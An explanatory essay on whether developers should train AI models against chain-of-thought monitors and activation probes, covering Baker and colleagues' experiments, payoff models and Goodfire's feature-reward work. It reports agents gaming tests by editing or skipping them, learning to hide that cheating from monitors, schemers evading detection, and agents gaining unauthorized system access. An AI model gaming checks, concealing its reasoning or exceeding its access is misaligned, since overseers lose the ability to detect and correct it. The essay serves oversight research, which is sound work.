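Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the argument in 2022, in a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, and it remains as point 27 in the updated version, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He argued that training a model against a detector of "unaligned thoughts", meaning plans or aims its developers would not want it to have, selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," he wrote. Training receives only the detector's score, and either change lowers it.

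Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, turned the warning into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). Developers may train a model on its output, but never on the method that produced the output or on the techniques researchers use to study that method, because they rely on those techniques to detect misbehavior, and training on them teaches the model to defeat them. The rule covers every technique for interpreting a model, including probes on activations and monitors that read the chain of thought.

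Mowshowitz also counts indirect pressure, arguing that some pressure on the reasoning builds up whenever information from a monitor affects any later model. By that standard, Baker and colleagues used a mild form of the technique when they repaired training environments in which their monitor had caught cheating. Mowshowitz admits that avoiding all such pressure is very hard. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes developers accidentally grading reasoning while training models they later released. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that grading only outputs can also affect the reasoning.

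*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations, makes a milder version of the argument. It gives two reasons why written reasoning can expose misbehaviour. The first is necessity. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information moves from earlier layers to later ones and can return to the early layers only through the text the model writes, so a long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought. The second is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when they could manage without it.

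Korbak and colleagues add that ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only the result, so the reasoning can contain things that training would punish in an answer, such as an intention to cheat. Once developers also grade the reasoning, training pushes the model to make it look good, just as it does with the answer.

Mowshowitz proposes a ban, but Korbak and colleagues think developers might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a dramatic improvement in the model's behaviour. They warn that an unconditional commitment to preserve monitorability could rule out useful safety methods. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, takes a similar position in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). It recommends that developers avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", but says other considerations may override this.

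### What the reasoning adds to a monitor

The rule matters only if the reasoning reveals something that actions do not. Baker and colleagues measured this while OpenAI was training its most advanced model at the time. The model had to add features to code so that all the unit tests, short programs that check the code, would pass. During training it discovered two hacks that worked in nearly every environment. It could exploit a bug to exit before all the tests had run, or raise an exception that caused the tests to be skipped.

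Both hacks leave recognizable strings in the code, so the researchers could find them afterwards with a text search and check how many their monitors had caught. Both monitors were GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, with the same instructions. The researchers gave one monitor the agent's actions and final outputs, and gave the other the agent's reasoning as well.

| Share of hacks caught | Actions and outputs only | With reasoning |
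|---|---|---|
| Exiting early | 40% | 93% |
| Skipping the tests | 80% | 97% |
| Both hacks together | 60% | 95% |

Precision, the share of flagged attempts that contained one of the two hacks, was 77% with the reasoning and 81% without it, so the extra detections did not come simply from flagging attempts less selectively. Both figures understate the monitors' accuracy, because flags for any other kind of cheating counted as false alarms. The monitor with access to the reasoning also found hacks specific to single tasks, such as decompiling a reference solution left in the files by mistake.

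A weak monitor can therefore supervise a stronger model, within limits. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, caught only 12% of the instances of the two hacks, even when it could read the reasoning. Baker and colleagues suspect that it struggled with the long instructions, because it often gave no verdict.

### Putting the monitor in the reward

If a monitor can recognize an intention to cheat, penalizing that intention might stop the cheating. To test this, Baker and colleagues used a less advanced reasoning model and tasks on which they could measure cheating without the monitor. The agent received a small codebase with some failing unit tests and earned a reward if it made every test pass. It could edit the tests, although the researchers had told it not to. They counted an attempt as cheating if the final code passed every test but failed at least one after they undid the agent's changes to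 the tests.

This measure misses some cheating, such as writing the expected answers directly into the code. But the researchers inspected the agent's work and found that editing the tests was the exploit it learned most easily.

At first, the agent earned reward only for passing the tests. It cheated more often as training went on, and it plainly described the cheating in its reasoning. By halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all the cheating.

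Baker and colleagues then trained a second agent that earned a reward only if the tests passed and the monitor flagged no cheating. It produced more genuine solutions than the first agent throughout training, and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall on that cheating fell to nearly zero.

A developer who saw only the test results and the monitor's verdicts would have thought the agent was capable and almost never cheated. The first agent would have looked much worse, although its cheating was easy to find and so could be fixed. As Yudkowsky predicted, the training produced some better behaviour and some misbehaviour that was harder to detect.

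The hacks in this experiment were simple enough for the agent to carry out without planning them in writing. Baker and colleagues think more complex hacks may be much harder to carry out without revealing them, which fits Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity. They expect this protection to weaken as models become able to do more without written reasoning. This change is already visible in GPT-6 Astra.

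### When hiding pays

A calculation shows how the same reward can first improve an agent and then teach it to hide. Suppose an attempt earns 1 if it passes the tests and the monitor does not flag it, and 0 otherwise. The average reward is then the chance of passing multiplied by the chance of not being flagged. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Strategy | Passes the tests | Flagged by the monitor | Average reward |
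|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 30% | 5% | 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 |
| Cheating, stated in the reasoning | 90% | 95% | 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
| Cheating, unstated | 90% | 5% | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 |

Without the monitor, cheating would earn 0.90 and honest work 0.30, so training would favour cheating. With the monitor, cheating earns less than honest work if the agent states its intention to cheat, so training favours honest work as long as the agent always states it. But once a few attempts happen to cheat without saying so, they earn three times as much as honest work, and training makes them more common, even if the agent never planned to deceive anyone.

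Greater skill can reverse the result. The monitor flags honest work and unstated cheating equally often, so honest work earns more only if it passes the tests more than 90% of the time. If it passes 95% of the time, it earns 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, more than the 0.855 for unstated cheating.

A better monitor can also make honesty pay. Let *p* be the chance that honest work succeeds, *f* the false-alarm rate, *q* the chance that cheating passes the tests and *c* the share of unstated cheating that the monitor catches. Honest work earns more when

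*p*(1 − *f*) > *q*(1 − *c*), or equivalently *c* > 1 − *p*(1 − *f*)/*q*

With the original 30% success rate, the threshold is 1 − 0.285/0.90, so the monitor must catch about 68% of unstated cheating before honesty earns more reward. On harder tasks, where honest work succeeds only 5% of the time, it must catch about 95%. The monitor therefore has to be more accurate on harder tasks, which are where developers most need help with supervision.

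The example assumes that the agent cheats just as successfully when it leaves the plan out of its reasoning. If a hack is so complicated that it passes only 30% of the time without a written plan, unstated cheating also earns 0.285 and its advantage disappears.

### Why not stop early?

Baker and colleagues' own results are a strong objection to the rule. A developer can still benefit from a monitor kept out of the reward by using it to filter the finished agent's attempts, rejecting suspicious ones until one passes. Baker and colleagues compared the two uses by letting each agent make up to 32 attempts at a task and keeping the first one the monitor accepted.

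Early in training, the agent with the monitor in its reward produced more genuine solutions than the filtered baseline agent and no more cheating. About 25% of the way through training, its rate of accepted cheating began to rise quickly, while the baseline's stayed low. The filter could not help the agent trained against the monitor because that agent had already learned to produce attempts that the monitor accepted.

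By midway through training, the baseline agent, by contrast, cheated so often and so openly that the monitor frequently rejected all 32 attempts. When this happens, the developer has spent compute on 32 attempts without getting a solution, but at least knows that something is wrong.

A filter that allows many attempts can also fail. Suppose an agent always cheats openly and the monitor independently misses 5% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of 32 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. The baseline's accepted cheating stayed low in this experiment, so the monitor must have missed fewer than 5% of attempts or missed them mainly on a few tasks.

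If developers could measure cheating directly in every environment, Baker and colleagues say, they could train against the monitor, stop before the hiding begins, and get a more capable and equally safe agent. The researchers could see the change at 25% only because they had built tasks with a known exploit. In ordinary training, nobody has a complete list of the ways to cheat, and the monitor flags little cheating whether the agent has stopped cheating or learned to hide it.

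OpenAI's summary of the work, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), acknowledges that light training pressure on a model's reasoning can make the model more capable and better behaved. It still urges developers to avoid strong pressure and to treat even light pressure with "extreme caution".

Developers could plant known exploits in some training tasks and stop training when hidden cheating appears there. That would be better than relying on the monitor, but the warning would come too late if hiding began earlier on tasks without a planted exploit. Baker and colleagues do not know whether hiding develops in every kind of environment at once or at different rates in each.

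### A monitor that could not see the actions

The monitor in the training experiment read only the agent's reasoning, so the agent could edit a test in a way that was obvious from its code and still receive the reward. Baker and colleagues chose this design to isolate the effect of pressure on the reasoning, but said that letting the monitor see everything would be more natural.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses a comment by Josh Levy, who argues that the design made hiding the easiest option because the agent had to remove the evidence only from its reasoning. If the monitor had also seen the edits, he suggests, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than disguising both the reasoning and the code.

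With OpenAI's frontier model, a monitor that saw only actions and outputs caught 60% of instances of the two hacks. As a rough guide, if a monitor caught 60% of unstated cheating in the payoff example, cheating would earn 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36, still more than the 0.285 for honest work. At 80%, the rate at which OpenAI's monitor caught the test-skipping hack, cheating would earn 0.18 and honest work would earn more. The result would therefore depend on the exploit, and the agent would tend to learn the exploits that the monitor catches least often. OpenAI's agent also had no reason to disguise its code, so recall could fall below 60% once training began to reward disguise.

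Given Levy's objection, the experiment shows that an agent can learn to hide when its monitor has a large blind spot, not that it will do so against every monitor. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, drew a similarly limited lesson in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, warning about static monitors, which stay the same while the agent trains. Mowshowitz replied that a monitor that changes during training should have essentially the same effect, but the experiment did not test this.

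### Which models survive the training

Another argument for the rule is based on the range of models that a training run might produce. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* divides them into three groups. Aligned models behave as intended, while weak and strong schemers both pursue hidden aims. A monitor can catch weak schemers at least some of the time, but strong schemers evade it. Let the probabilities of aligned models, weak schemers and strong schemers be *a*, *w* and *s*, respectively.

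Suppose that training against the monitor eliminates weak schemers and has no other effect. The probability of a strong schemer then becomes *s*/(*a* + *s*). If *a* is 60%, *w* is 30% and *s* is 10%, this probability rises from 10% to 10/70, or about 14%. The probability that the model is aligned also rises, from 60% to about 86%.

Training might also teach a more general lesson that favours aligned models over strong schemers. Suppose it multiplies the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers by *R*. The probability of a strong schemer is then *s*/(*s* + *Ra*), which is lower than *s* only if

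*R* > 1 + *w*/*a*

In the example, *R* must exceed 1.5. If weak schemers had a probability of 60% and aligned models 30%, *R* would have to exceed 3. A developer that catches more of its candidate models scheming should be more cautious about training against the monitor, although it also has more examples to train on.

The conclusion depends on how much worse an undetected schemer is than a detected one. In the first example, training cuts the total chance of a misaligned model from 40% to 14%. That is a bad trade only if the developer would have discovered the weak schemers and kept them from doing harm. Training may be the better choice for a developer that intends to release the model whatever the monitor finds, and the essay allows for such cases. It also sets aside the safer option of studying the examples the monitor caught and changing the training process that produced them.

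Nobody knows the value of *R* for a real model. The essay suggests estimating it by building several monitors with unrelated errors, training against some and testing with the others. One commenter doubted that researchers could yet find enough such monitors, and added that an organisation has an incentive to declare success once the most obvious measure shows nothing wrong.

### Keeping a detector in reserve

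Critics of the rule point out that all training uses imperfect stand-ins for what developers want. Developers routinely reward answers that look good to a human or another model, even though such answers can also be deceptive. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the position paper, asks why such pressure should be acceptable on a model's behaviour but forbidden on its internals. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes his argument and tentatively favours using more of these signals. The rule could also be made consistent by extending it to behaviour. According to the same essay, the researcher John Wentworth objects even to training against detectors of bad outputs.

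Bronson Schoen's reply to Nanda, also quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, gives a reason to treat the two differently. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the reasoning that led to it. Developers who train on the reasoning may still be able to check the activations. But if they train on the activations and no longer detect the bad behaviour, the model may have obfuscated its activations, and they have no earlier stage left to check.

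This is also the main reason to keep probes out of training. Baker and colleagues describe activations as a natural backup for written reasoning, with complementary strengths. Any capable model can read English reasoning, while researchers have to build probes for each model separately because the activations that represent a concept differ between models. But activations contain everything the model computes, including what it never writes down. Baker and colleagues' reasoning monitors were less effective against simple tricks that exploit superficial patterns in a grader, and monitoring activations might catch some of those.

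Evidence on probes is more mixed than the rule suggests. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) cites several studies in which the monitored score fell while the behaviour continued. It also notes that the result for activation monitors depends on how accurate the detector is, how strong the optimization pressure is and how far the model is allowed to change. Supporters of rewarding models based on their internal signals think developers can choose these conditions well enough to make this safe.

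Schoen's argument supports a weaker rule than Mowshowitz's. The weaker rule requires developers to keep at least one trustworthy detector out of training, but not every detector. The two rules have the same effect if developers have only one detector they trust, or if training against one detector also disables the others.

Schoen also worries about the burden of proof, because he expects companies to use any method that helps with capability or deployment unless someone has shown that it causes obfuscation. Nanda answers that outside researchers could easily test for this, and fears that a taboo based on guesses would stop promising research. Their disagreement is partly about institutions, since a simple prohibition is easier to follow and check than a rule that depends on careful measurement by a company with a product to release.

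### The monitorability tax

A developer who keeps the monitor out of training, so that the model's reasoning stays informative, might have to release a slightly less capable model or spend more on running it. Baker and colleagues call this the *monitorability tax*. In their experiment, part of the tax was a loss of genuine solutions, because the agent trained with the monitor in its reward produced more of them than the agent trained without it.

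OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* later gave the term "monitorability tax" a more concrete meaning. A developer can often choose between a large model that reasons briefly and a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can reach similar capability and is easier to monitor, but the tax is the additional computing power it uses.

Developers have other reasons to interfere with the reasoning. Shorter reasoning is cheaper, but gives a monitor less to read. Customers like to see the reasoning, but it may contain dangerous information or offensive remarks that a company would want to train away. A separate model can solve this last problem fairly easily by showing users a cleaned-up summary while the original stays unrestricted. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend that developers publish raw reasoning, to avoid pressuring them to sanitize it.

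Mowshowitz argues that accepting the tax is often in a developer's own interest. He would rather have one reliable employee than three who might cheat whenever he looked away, and he thinks a customer with an important task would pay several times as much for a system that was 10% more reliable. But he recognizes that some of the benefits of a safe model go to the public, which gives the developer reason to spend too little on safety.

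Keeping monitors out of training removes only one cause of hidden misbehaviour, so it does not guarantee honest reasoning. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, agreed that developers should probably avoid optimizing the chain of thought, but warned against treating this as a cure-all, because a sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of its reasoning without being trained to.

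Competition could also push companies to abandon readable reasoning. When OpenAI published its recommendation in 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed it but predicted that companies would eventually find more efficient ways for models to reason without readable text. Executives would then have to give up readable reasoning, fall behind, or agree with rivals to keep it, and he expected most to give it up.

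OpenAI still says it aims to avoid strong pressure on chains of thought, and has promised to report monitorability results for new reasoning models as long as such monitoring remains important to its safety strategy. That policy covers training on the reasoning, but a company can also lose monitorability by changing how its models reason. In September, *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) drew attention to a report in The Information that OpenAI was experimenting with a technique that would make models reveal less of their thinking, and cited the position paper in objecting to the technique. In November, *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argued that making AI more capable must not reduce people's ability to scrutinize it. It was written after OpenAI agents had gained unauthorized access to computer systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and at OpenAI itself.

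## The case for rewarding models with their own internal signals

A developer who keeps probes out of training gives up a signal that may be hard to replace. Reinforcement learning has worked best where a quick and reliable test exists, such as running code or checking the answer to a mathematics problem. Nobody has such a test for a long answer about a historical figure or a point of law. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) studied long answers like these, which made about 64 checkable claims each. Grading them required a second language model with web search, and reinforcement learning needs grades for many attempts.

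Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting AI models, propose taking the grade from the model itself. Language models often *hallucinate*, or state falsehoods as facts, but their activations can contain signs of doubt that don't appear in the text. A small probe can detect those signs with little computation.

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's summary of the work, offers some possible reasons why a model might contain information about its own errors and still make them. The same model also writes fiction, so it may not be confident that a task calls for facts. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent confidence because checking the facts would have taken too many resources. Or the parts of the network that check a fact may connect poorly to the parts that produce the claim.

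Other defenders of the approach think cost is the lesser issue. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, points out that some goals are easier to specify with internal signals than with outputs. A developer might want to know whether a model did something for the right reasons, or only because it detected that someone was watching. The forum writer williawa (2026), in *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, argues that rewarding outputs cannot distinguish these cases, because a capable enough model would learn to produce good-looking outputs whatever its aims were. In that case, internal signals would be worth having even if grading outputs were free.

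### Intentional design

Goodfire presents its work on hallucinations as an early example of a larger programme. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, describes current training as guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data or the reward, and train again. He wants interpretability tools to show what a model is about to learn from each example, so that developers can steer it during training.

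The essay gives the example of a text that solves mathematics problems in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at mathematics but also starts to talk like a pirate all the time. Interpretability tools can split the proposed change to the weights into labelled parts, some about mathematics and some about pirates. Deleting the pirate parts eventually fails because training on the data still rewards pirate speech, so the model learns another way to represent it.

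McGrath concludes that developers should arrange training so that the behaviour they want is also an easy way to score well, rather than work against backpropagation, the calculation that determines how each weight should change to reduce the loss. Critics doubt that this avoids the problem. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) argues that choosing among the parts of an update helps only if the developer can interpret all of them correctly. Otherwise, the training pressure shifts to whatever nobody understands.

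### How feature rewards work

Reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR) is simpler than the method in the pirate example. It uses probes only to calculate the reward and doesn't modify the update. "Feature" here means a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept, such as factual doubt.

Prasad and colleagues had Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, write long factual answers to about 20,000 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, picked out the factual claims and used web search to label each as supported or hallucinated. The researchers then trained probes to predict Gemini's labels from Gemma's activations. These probes are somewhat more elaborate than a single weighted sum, since they can give some words more weight than others.

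Suppose Gemma writes that Marie Curie was born in Kraków, when she was born in Warsaw. A *localization probe* reads each word and marks where the claim about her birthplace begins and ends. A *classification probe* then reads the activations across that claim and estimates the probability that it is false. If the estimate is, say, 0.85, it exceeds the 0.7 threshold the researchers used in their evaluation, and the claim goes back to the model.

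In a separate context, Gemma must now choose whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and write a response to match. It might retract the claim by saying it is unsure where Curie was born, or correct it by saying she was born in Warsaw.

Two further probes grade these responses. Retractions and corrections need different probes because they have to meet different standards. A good retraction identifies the doubtful claim and admits uncertainty, while a good correction must also supply the right fact. The reward multiplies the relevant probe's score by two others:

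*R* = legibility × relevance × *p*(the response resolves the error)

The original Gemma judges the text to give the first two scores, legibility and relevance. The three scores are multiplied, so if the correction to Warsaw scores 1 for legibility, 0.9 for relevance and 0.8 from the probe, its reward is 0.72. A response that is gibberish or off topic gets almost no reward, even if the probe scores it highly.

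Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Retracting is easier than correcting, so a model might learn to retract everything. The researchers prevented this by adjusting the rewards during the 360-step training run to keep about 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

### Why the probes read a frozen copy

The most important safeguard is that the reward probes do not read the model in training. The trained model writes a response, the original Gemma reads it, and the probes score the original's activations. Let *y* be the response, *h*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*) the activations that a model with weights θ produces when it reads *y*, and θ₀ the original weights. The two possible rewards are

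reading the trained model: *p*(*h*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*))

reading the frozen copy: *p*(*h*<sub>θ₀</sub>(*y*))

In the first, the score can rise because the response has improved or because θ has changed so that the probe scores the same bad response higher. The second does not contain θ, so the score can rise only if the text changes. A model that still wrote "Kraków" but represented it differently would get the same score. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same safeguard when rewarding a model for the training tasks it generates.

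The model can still find text that fools the frozen copy. Gemma might learn, for example, that confidently mentioning an archive makes the original treat a false correction as sound. The legibility and relevance scores rule out some of these tricks, but they come from the same original model and may miss the same tricks the probe misses. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* also tried an ensemble of probes, optimizing the worst case among them so that the model could not exploit the flaws of any single one.

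Another limitation of the frozen copy is that it can supply a useful signal only about things the original model represents. If training takes the model well beyond that, a probe on the original may give good and bad work similar scores. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* warns that a probe can classify held-out examples well and still give almost the same reward to everything the current model writes, which leaves little variation in reward to train on.

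### What the 58% consists of

Prasad and colleagues report that their complete system reduced hallucinations by 58% compared with the original Gemma. That figure is for the trained model running with its probes, not the trained model alone. With best-of-32 sampling, the model wrote 32 responses for each flagged claim, the system selected the action that most of them took, and the probe picked the best response that took that action.

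| Source of the reduction | False claims removed, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
| Inserting responses into the answer changes what the model writes next | 35 |
| The responses themselves fix or retract false claims, on net | 13 |

Only the first row measures a change in the model's unaided behaviour. That change is still notable because training rewarded the model for repairing claims, not for writing accurate first drafts.

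Much of the largest reduction in the table comes from the set-up. When a correction appears in the middle of an answer, the model does not build on the original mistake, and it may become more careful in general. Goodfire reports that this effect alone produced a 24.9% reduction when responses from the untrained Gemma were inserted. Part of the extra caution was saying less, as answers with insertions made about 59 claims, compared with about 64 from the original model.

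Prasad and colleagues compared two partial versions of the system. The trained model without insertions achieved a total reduction of 31%, and the untrained model with monitoring and insertions did about as well. Training therefore accounted for perhaps half of the full system's reduction, and a developer could have achieved the other half with probes that were never used in the reward.

The system also dealt with only about a third of the trained model's false claims. The probes caught 56% of them, and of those caught, the model corrected 22% and properly retracted 36%. In rare cases, repeated insertions pushed the model so far from ordinary text that its answers broke down.

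Training did little visible damage. Without insertions, the trained model made as many claims as before, so it had not reduced its errors by becoming vague. Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons. Scores on ten standard tests stayed within about one percentage point, except for a two-point fall on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

The cost saving is less open to dispute. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the grader would have cost $344,064 over the first 300 training steps. Scoring with the probes cost about $3,818, or 90 times less. (Goodfire's summary puts the probe cost at roughly $2,500 for all 360 steps.) The comparison covers grading during training and leaves out the one-time cost of having Gemini label the probes' training examples.

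### Did the model know more than it could say?

The researchers tested whether activations hold information the model fails to express. They collected up to 256 responses to each false claim from the untrained Gemma, then chose the best one, once with the reward probes and once by asking Gemma to grade its own responses from 1 to 10. When there were 256 responses to choose from, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's.

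This comparison supports the claim but somewhat overstates it. The probes were trained on labels that Gemini produced with web search, while Gemma received only an instruction to grade. Some of the probes' advantage may therefore come from training on good labels. A Gemma trained on the same labels to write its verdicts would have been a fairer comparison, though it would have taken more compute to run.

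### Did the probes survive?

If the model had learned to evade its probes, they should have stopped working on it. Prasad and colleagues looked at two sets of probes, and the set that detects false claims still worked on the trained model's own activations, with 85% of the claims it flagged being false. This is not very surprising, because the reward never depended on these probes.

The probes that grade corrections and retractions are a better test, because training directly pushed the model towards higher scores on them. The researchers used these probes to choose among 32 responses, first with activations from the original model and then with activations from the trained one. The chosen responses fixed or retracted essentially the same share of errors either way. The researchers could therefore discard the frozen copy of the original model after training and still use the probes.

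Goodfire takes this as evidence that changing the behaviour was easier than changing the representations. But the frozen copy removed any reward for changing the representations, so the result mainly shows that they did not drift by accident. The result also comes from a single training run.

A check that doesn't rely on the probes is needed to show that they scored the text correctly. Gemini checked claims on the web and found that the model's responses resolved more errors as training went on. This is reassuring, but Gemini had also provided the labels for the probes, using the same prompts and tools, so any consistent mistake it makes would affect both the reward and the evaluation. The researchers audited samples by hand to reduce this risk.

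### Why hallucination may be the easy case

williawa gives a reason to expect rewards from an accurate probe to work. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the rewarded attempts have in common. If the probe is accurate at the start, most of the attempts it passes are honest, so training mainly strengthens honesty.

The argument depends on how often the model succeeds honestly. Suppose a model makes 320 attempts at some coding tasks. Half succeed honestly, half succeed by cheating, and the probe flags 95% of the cheating attempts and none of the honest ones. If training rewards only the unflagged successes, it rewards 160 honest attempts and 8 dishonest ones, so about 95% of the rewarded attempts are honest. But if the tasks are so hard that only 4 attempts succeed honestly, while 160 still succeed by cheating, the probe again misses 8, and two thirds of the rewarded attempts are dishonest.

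Hallucination resembles the first case, because a model that does not know something can always say so. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a research review by a defender of the method, gives this as the likely reason for Goodfire's success. It leaves open whether probe penalties would push a model to disguise its activations on tasks where honest solutions are much harder to find. Prasad and colleagues also concede that evasion might become easier than honesty with further training.

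Deception also differs because nobody can look up a model's intentions the way Gemini could look up Curie's birthplace. A deception probe trained on lies that a model was told to write might miss deception that the model chose on its own. If the probe's scores then improved, the developer would have no equivalent of web search to confirm that the model had become more honest.

The defenders largely accept that the hallucination result does not settle the matter. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, said in *Thinking in Silico*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that it would be bad to use these techniques on "alignment critical properties" given current understanding. He did not know whether they would prevent deception if training pushed hard towards it. In Goodfire's own experience, models sometimes evaded the probe and sometimes didn't, although the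 company had made such reward methods work on models with about a trillion parameters.

Balsam replies to the critics that nobody has explained how to produce aligned models without intervening in training. Monitoring a finished model might suffice if its weights stay fixed, but not if future models keep learning while in use. Nanda adds that a probe does not have to withstand every possible attack. Models tend to learn whichever behavior is easiest, so when an acceptable behavior is available, evading the probe only has to be harder to learn than that behavior. He also doubts that developers would be giving up a proven safeguard, since he does not yet trust any lie detector based on a model's internals.

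These replies make a good case for research. But internal signals are most attractive for properties such as a model's real motives, and Balsam advises against using them for those properties at present.

### Conditions for using internals in training

The defenders disagree about which uses are safe. Nanda worries most about repeatedly retraining a probe while the model trains. Each new probe finds the concept wherever it has moved, so training pushes the model to stop representing it in any form a probe can read. If the probe stays fixed, researchers can probably train a new one afterwards to find the concept.

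He is also less worried about using this method to improve a model's skills than about using it to make the model safe. Training a model to write tidier code seems unlikely to damage a lie detector, but training it not to cheat might, because cheating and deception may share internal representations.

*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* argues that developers can train on some detectors if the ones they hold back are not correlated with them. By that standard, it argues, probes are better to train on than monitors that read the chain of thought, because researchers can hold back probes from other layers or train new ones. People also cannot read activations directly, so training on activations takes less away from human auditors than training on written reasoning.

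*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) sets the strictest condition. Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that the straightforward version is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models, but he thinks the human brain does something similar safely enough to be worth studying. People feel distress just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so some part of the brain must read beliefs and turn them into reward or punishment. In his account, that signal changes what people want without directly changing what they believe, so they cannot easily escape the distress by ceasing to represent the friend's pain.

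Language models have no such division between beliefs and desires. The frozen copy reproduces one feature of it, since the reward never changes the network that the probe reads. Byrnes later cautioned that the reward will still strengthen any existing deceptive plan that doesn't trigger the probe. This caveat applies to both the division and the frozen copy.

### The dispute over selling the methods

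The argument gained commercial backing in February 2026, when Goodfire announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. A LessWrong post, *themanxloiner's shortform*, asked how much this mattered for interpretability research. One critic replied that Goodfire's "whole value proposition" was to measure misalignment and then train against the measurement, which the critic expected to make models harder to interpret. Under the guess-and-check process that McGrath wants to replace, the critic argued, developers do not optimize a model's internals to look good, so those internals remain fairly trustworthy evidence.

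Critics particularly worried that Goodfire would sell such methods to frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. McGrath replied in the thread that this was highly unlikely because they would be terrible customers. He argued that there are few of them and each would want exclusive rights, so the price would have to be enormous, giving the developer a strong reason to build the technology itself. He also said he would endorse using the methods in a frontier training run only after finding a strong way to keep testing separate from training. In March, The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* reported that he and Balsam thought the techniques probably should not be used on frontier models yet.

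McGrath did not promise to refuse such customers altogether, because Goodfire might want to sell them harmless products, such as tools for monitoring models in use. It might also sell them modest improvements to training, and he gave reducing hallucinations as an example. And a technique that made models safer would do no good if nobody used it on the models that mattered.

The critic welcomed these assurances but was not fully persuaded, because a frontier developer could acquire the whole company and avoid the difficulties of a sale. The critic also cited Goodfire's use of non-disparagement agreements as a reason to doubt that it would respond well to evidence of risk. McGrath called the concern fair and said the company had dropped the agreements from its standard paperwork.

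They also disagreed about how hard the methods are to adopt. McGrath expected useful techniques to require major changes to a developer's training systems, and Nanda at first said much the same. A commenter on Nanda's post estimated that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days, and Nanda conceded that this version would be only "fairly annoying" to implement. He also noted that the reward models developers have long used are essentially probes on a network's last layer, and that they have done no obvious harm to interpretability so far.

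By July, Goodfire was offering a private test version of Silico, a research platform with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on models. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises it as the first platform for "intentional model design". The company also announced that Silico had reproduced the feature-reward experiment. An individual subscription costs $1,000 a month. Balsam said in The Cognitive Revolution's interview that Goodfire restricts some uses, including work on cyberattacks and removing the safeguards from very large models.

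A promise not to sell to frontier developers would do little to stop them from using this method, because Prasad and colleagues published it and, apart from the probes, it uses standard reinforcement learning. Nanda doubts a developer would pay more than about $25 million for techniques it could rediscover itself, and expects the developer would need its own experts to make them work. Whether a frontier developer adopts feature rewards therefore depends more on its standards of evidence than on who Goodfire sells to.

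## The case for training explanations to be faithful

Feature rewards use a model's internal signals to improve what it writes. Other researchers want to train the explanations themselves, and think this is safe if developers reward an explanation for how much it reveals about what the model does. When Baker and colleagues put a monitor in the reward, their agent got a higher reward for reasoning that looked innocent, whether or not it was true. On this view, the mistake was to reward reasoning for how it looked. Under the proposed reward, an innocent-looking account of a cheat would get a lower reward, because it would lead a reader to expect honest work.

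The two established approaches to interpretability are to explain finished models and to build only models whose design makes them explainable. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) presented training for faithful explanations as an emerging alternative. It warned that researchers had taken faithfulness for granted under both established approaches and could easily do so again.

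### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea furthest. Ordinary training shapes the chain of thought to help the model reach a high-scoring answer, so nothing makes the model keep details that only a monitor needs to predict misbehaviour. Rewarding the model whenever a monitor judges it correctly would require labelled examples of every kind of misbehaviour, including kinds nobody has thought of. Anwar and colleagues therefore reward the reasoning for carrying information about the output in general.

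Their measure is conditional mutual information:

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *H*(*O* | *X*) − *H*(*O* | *X*, *Z*)

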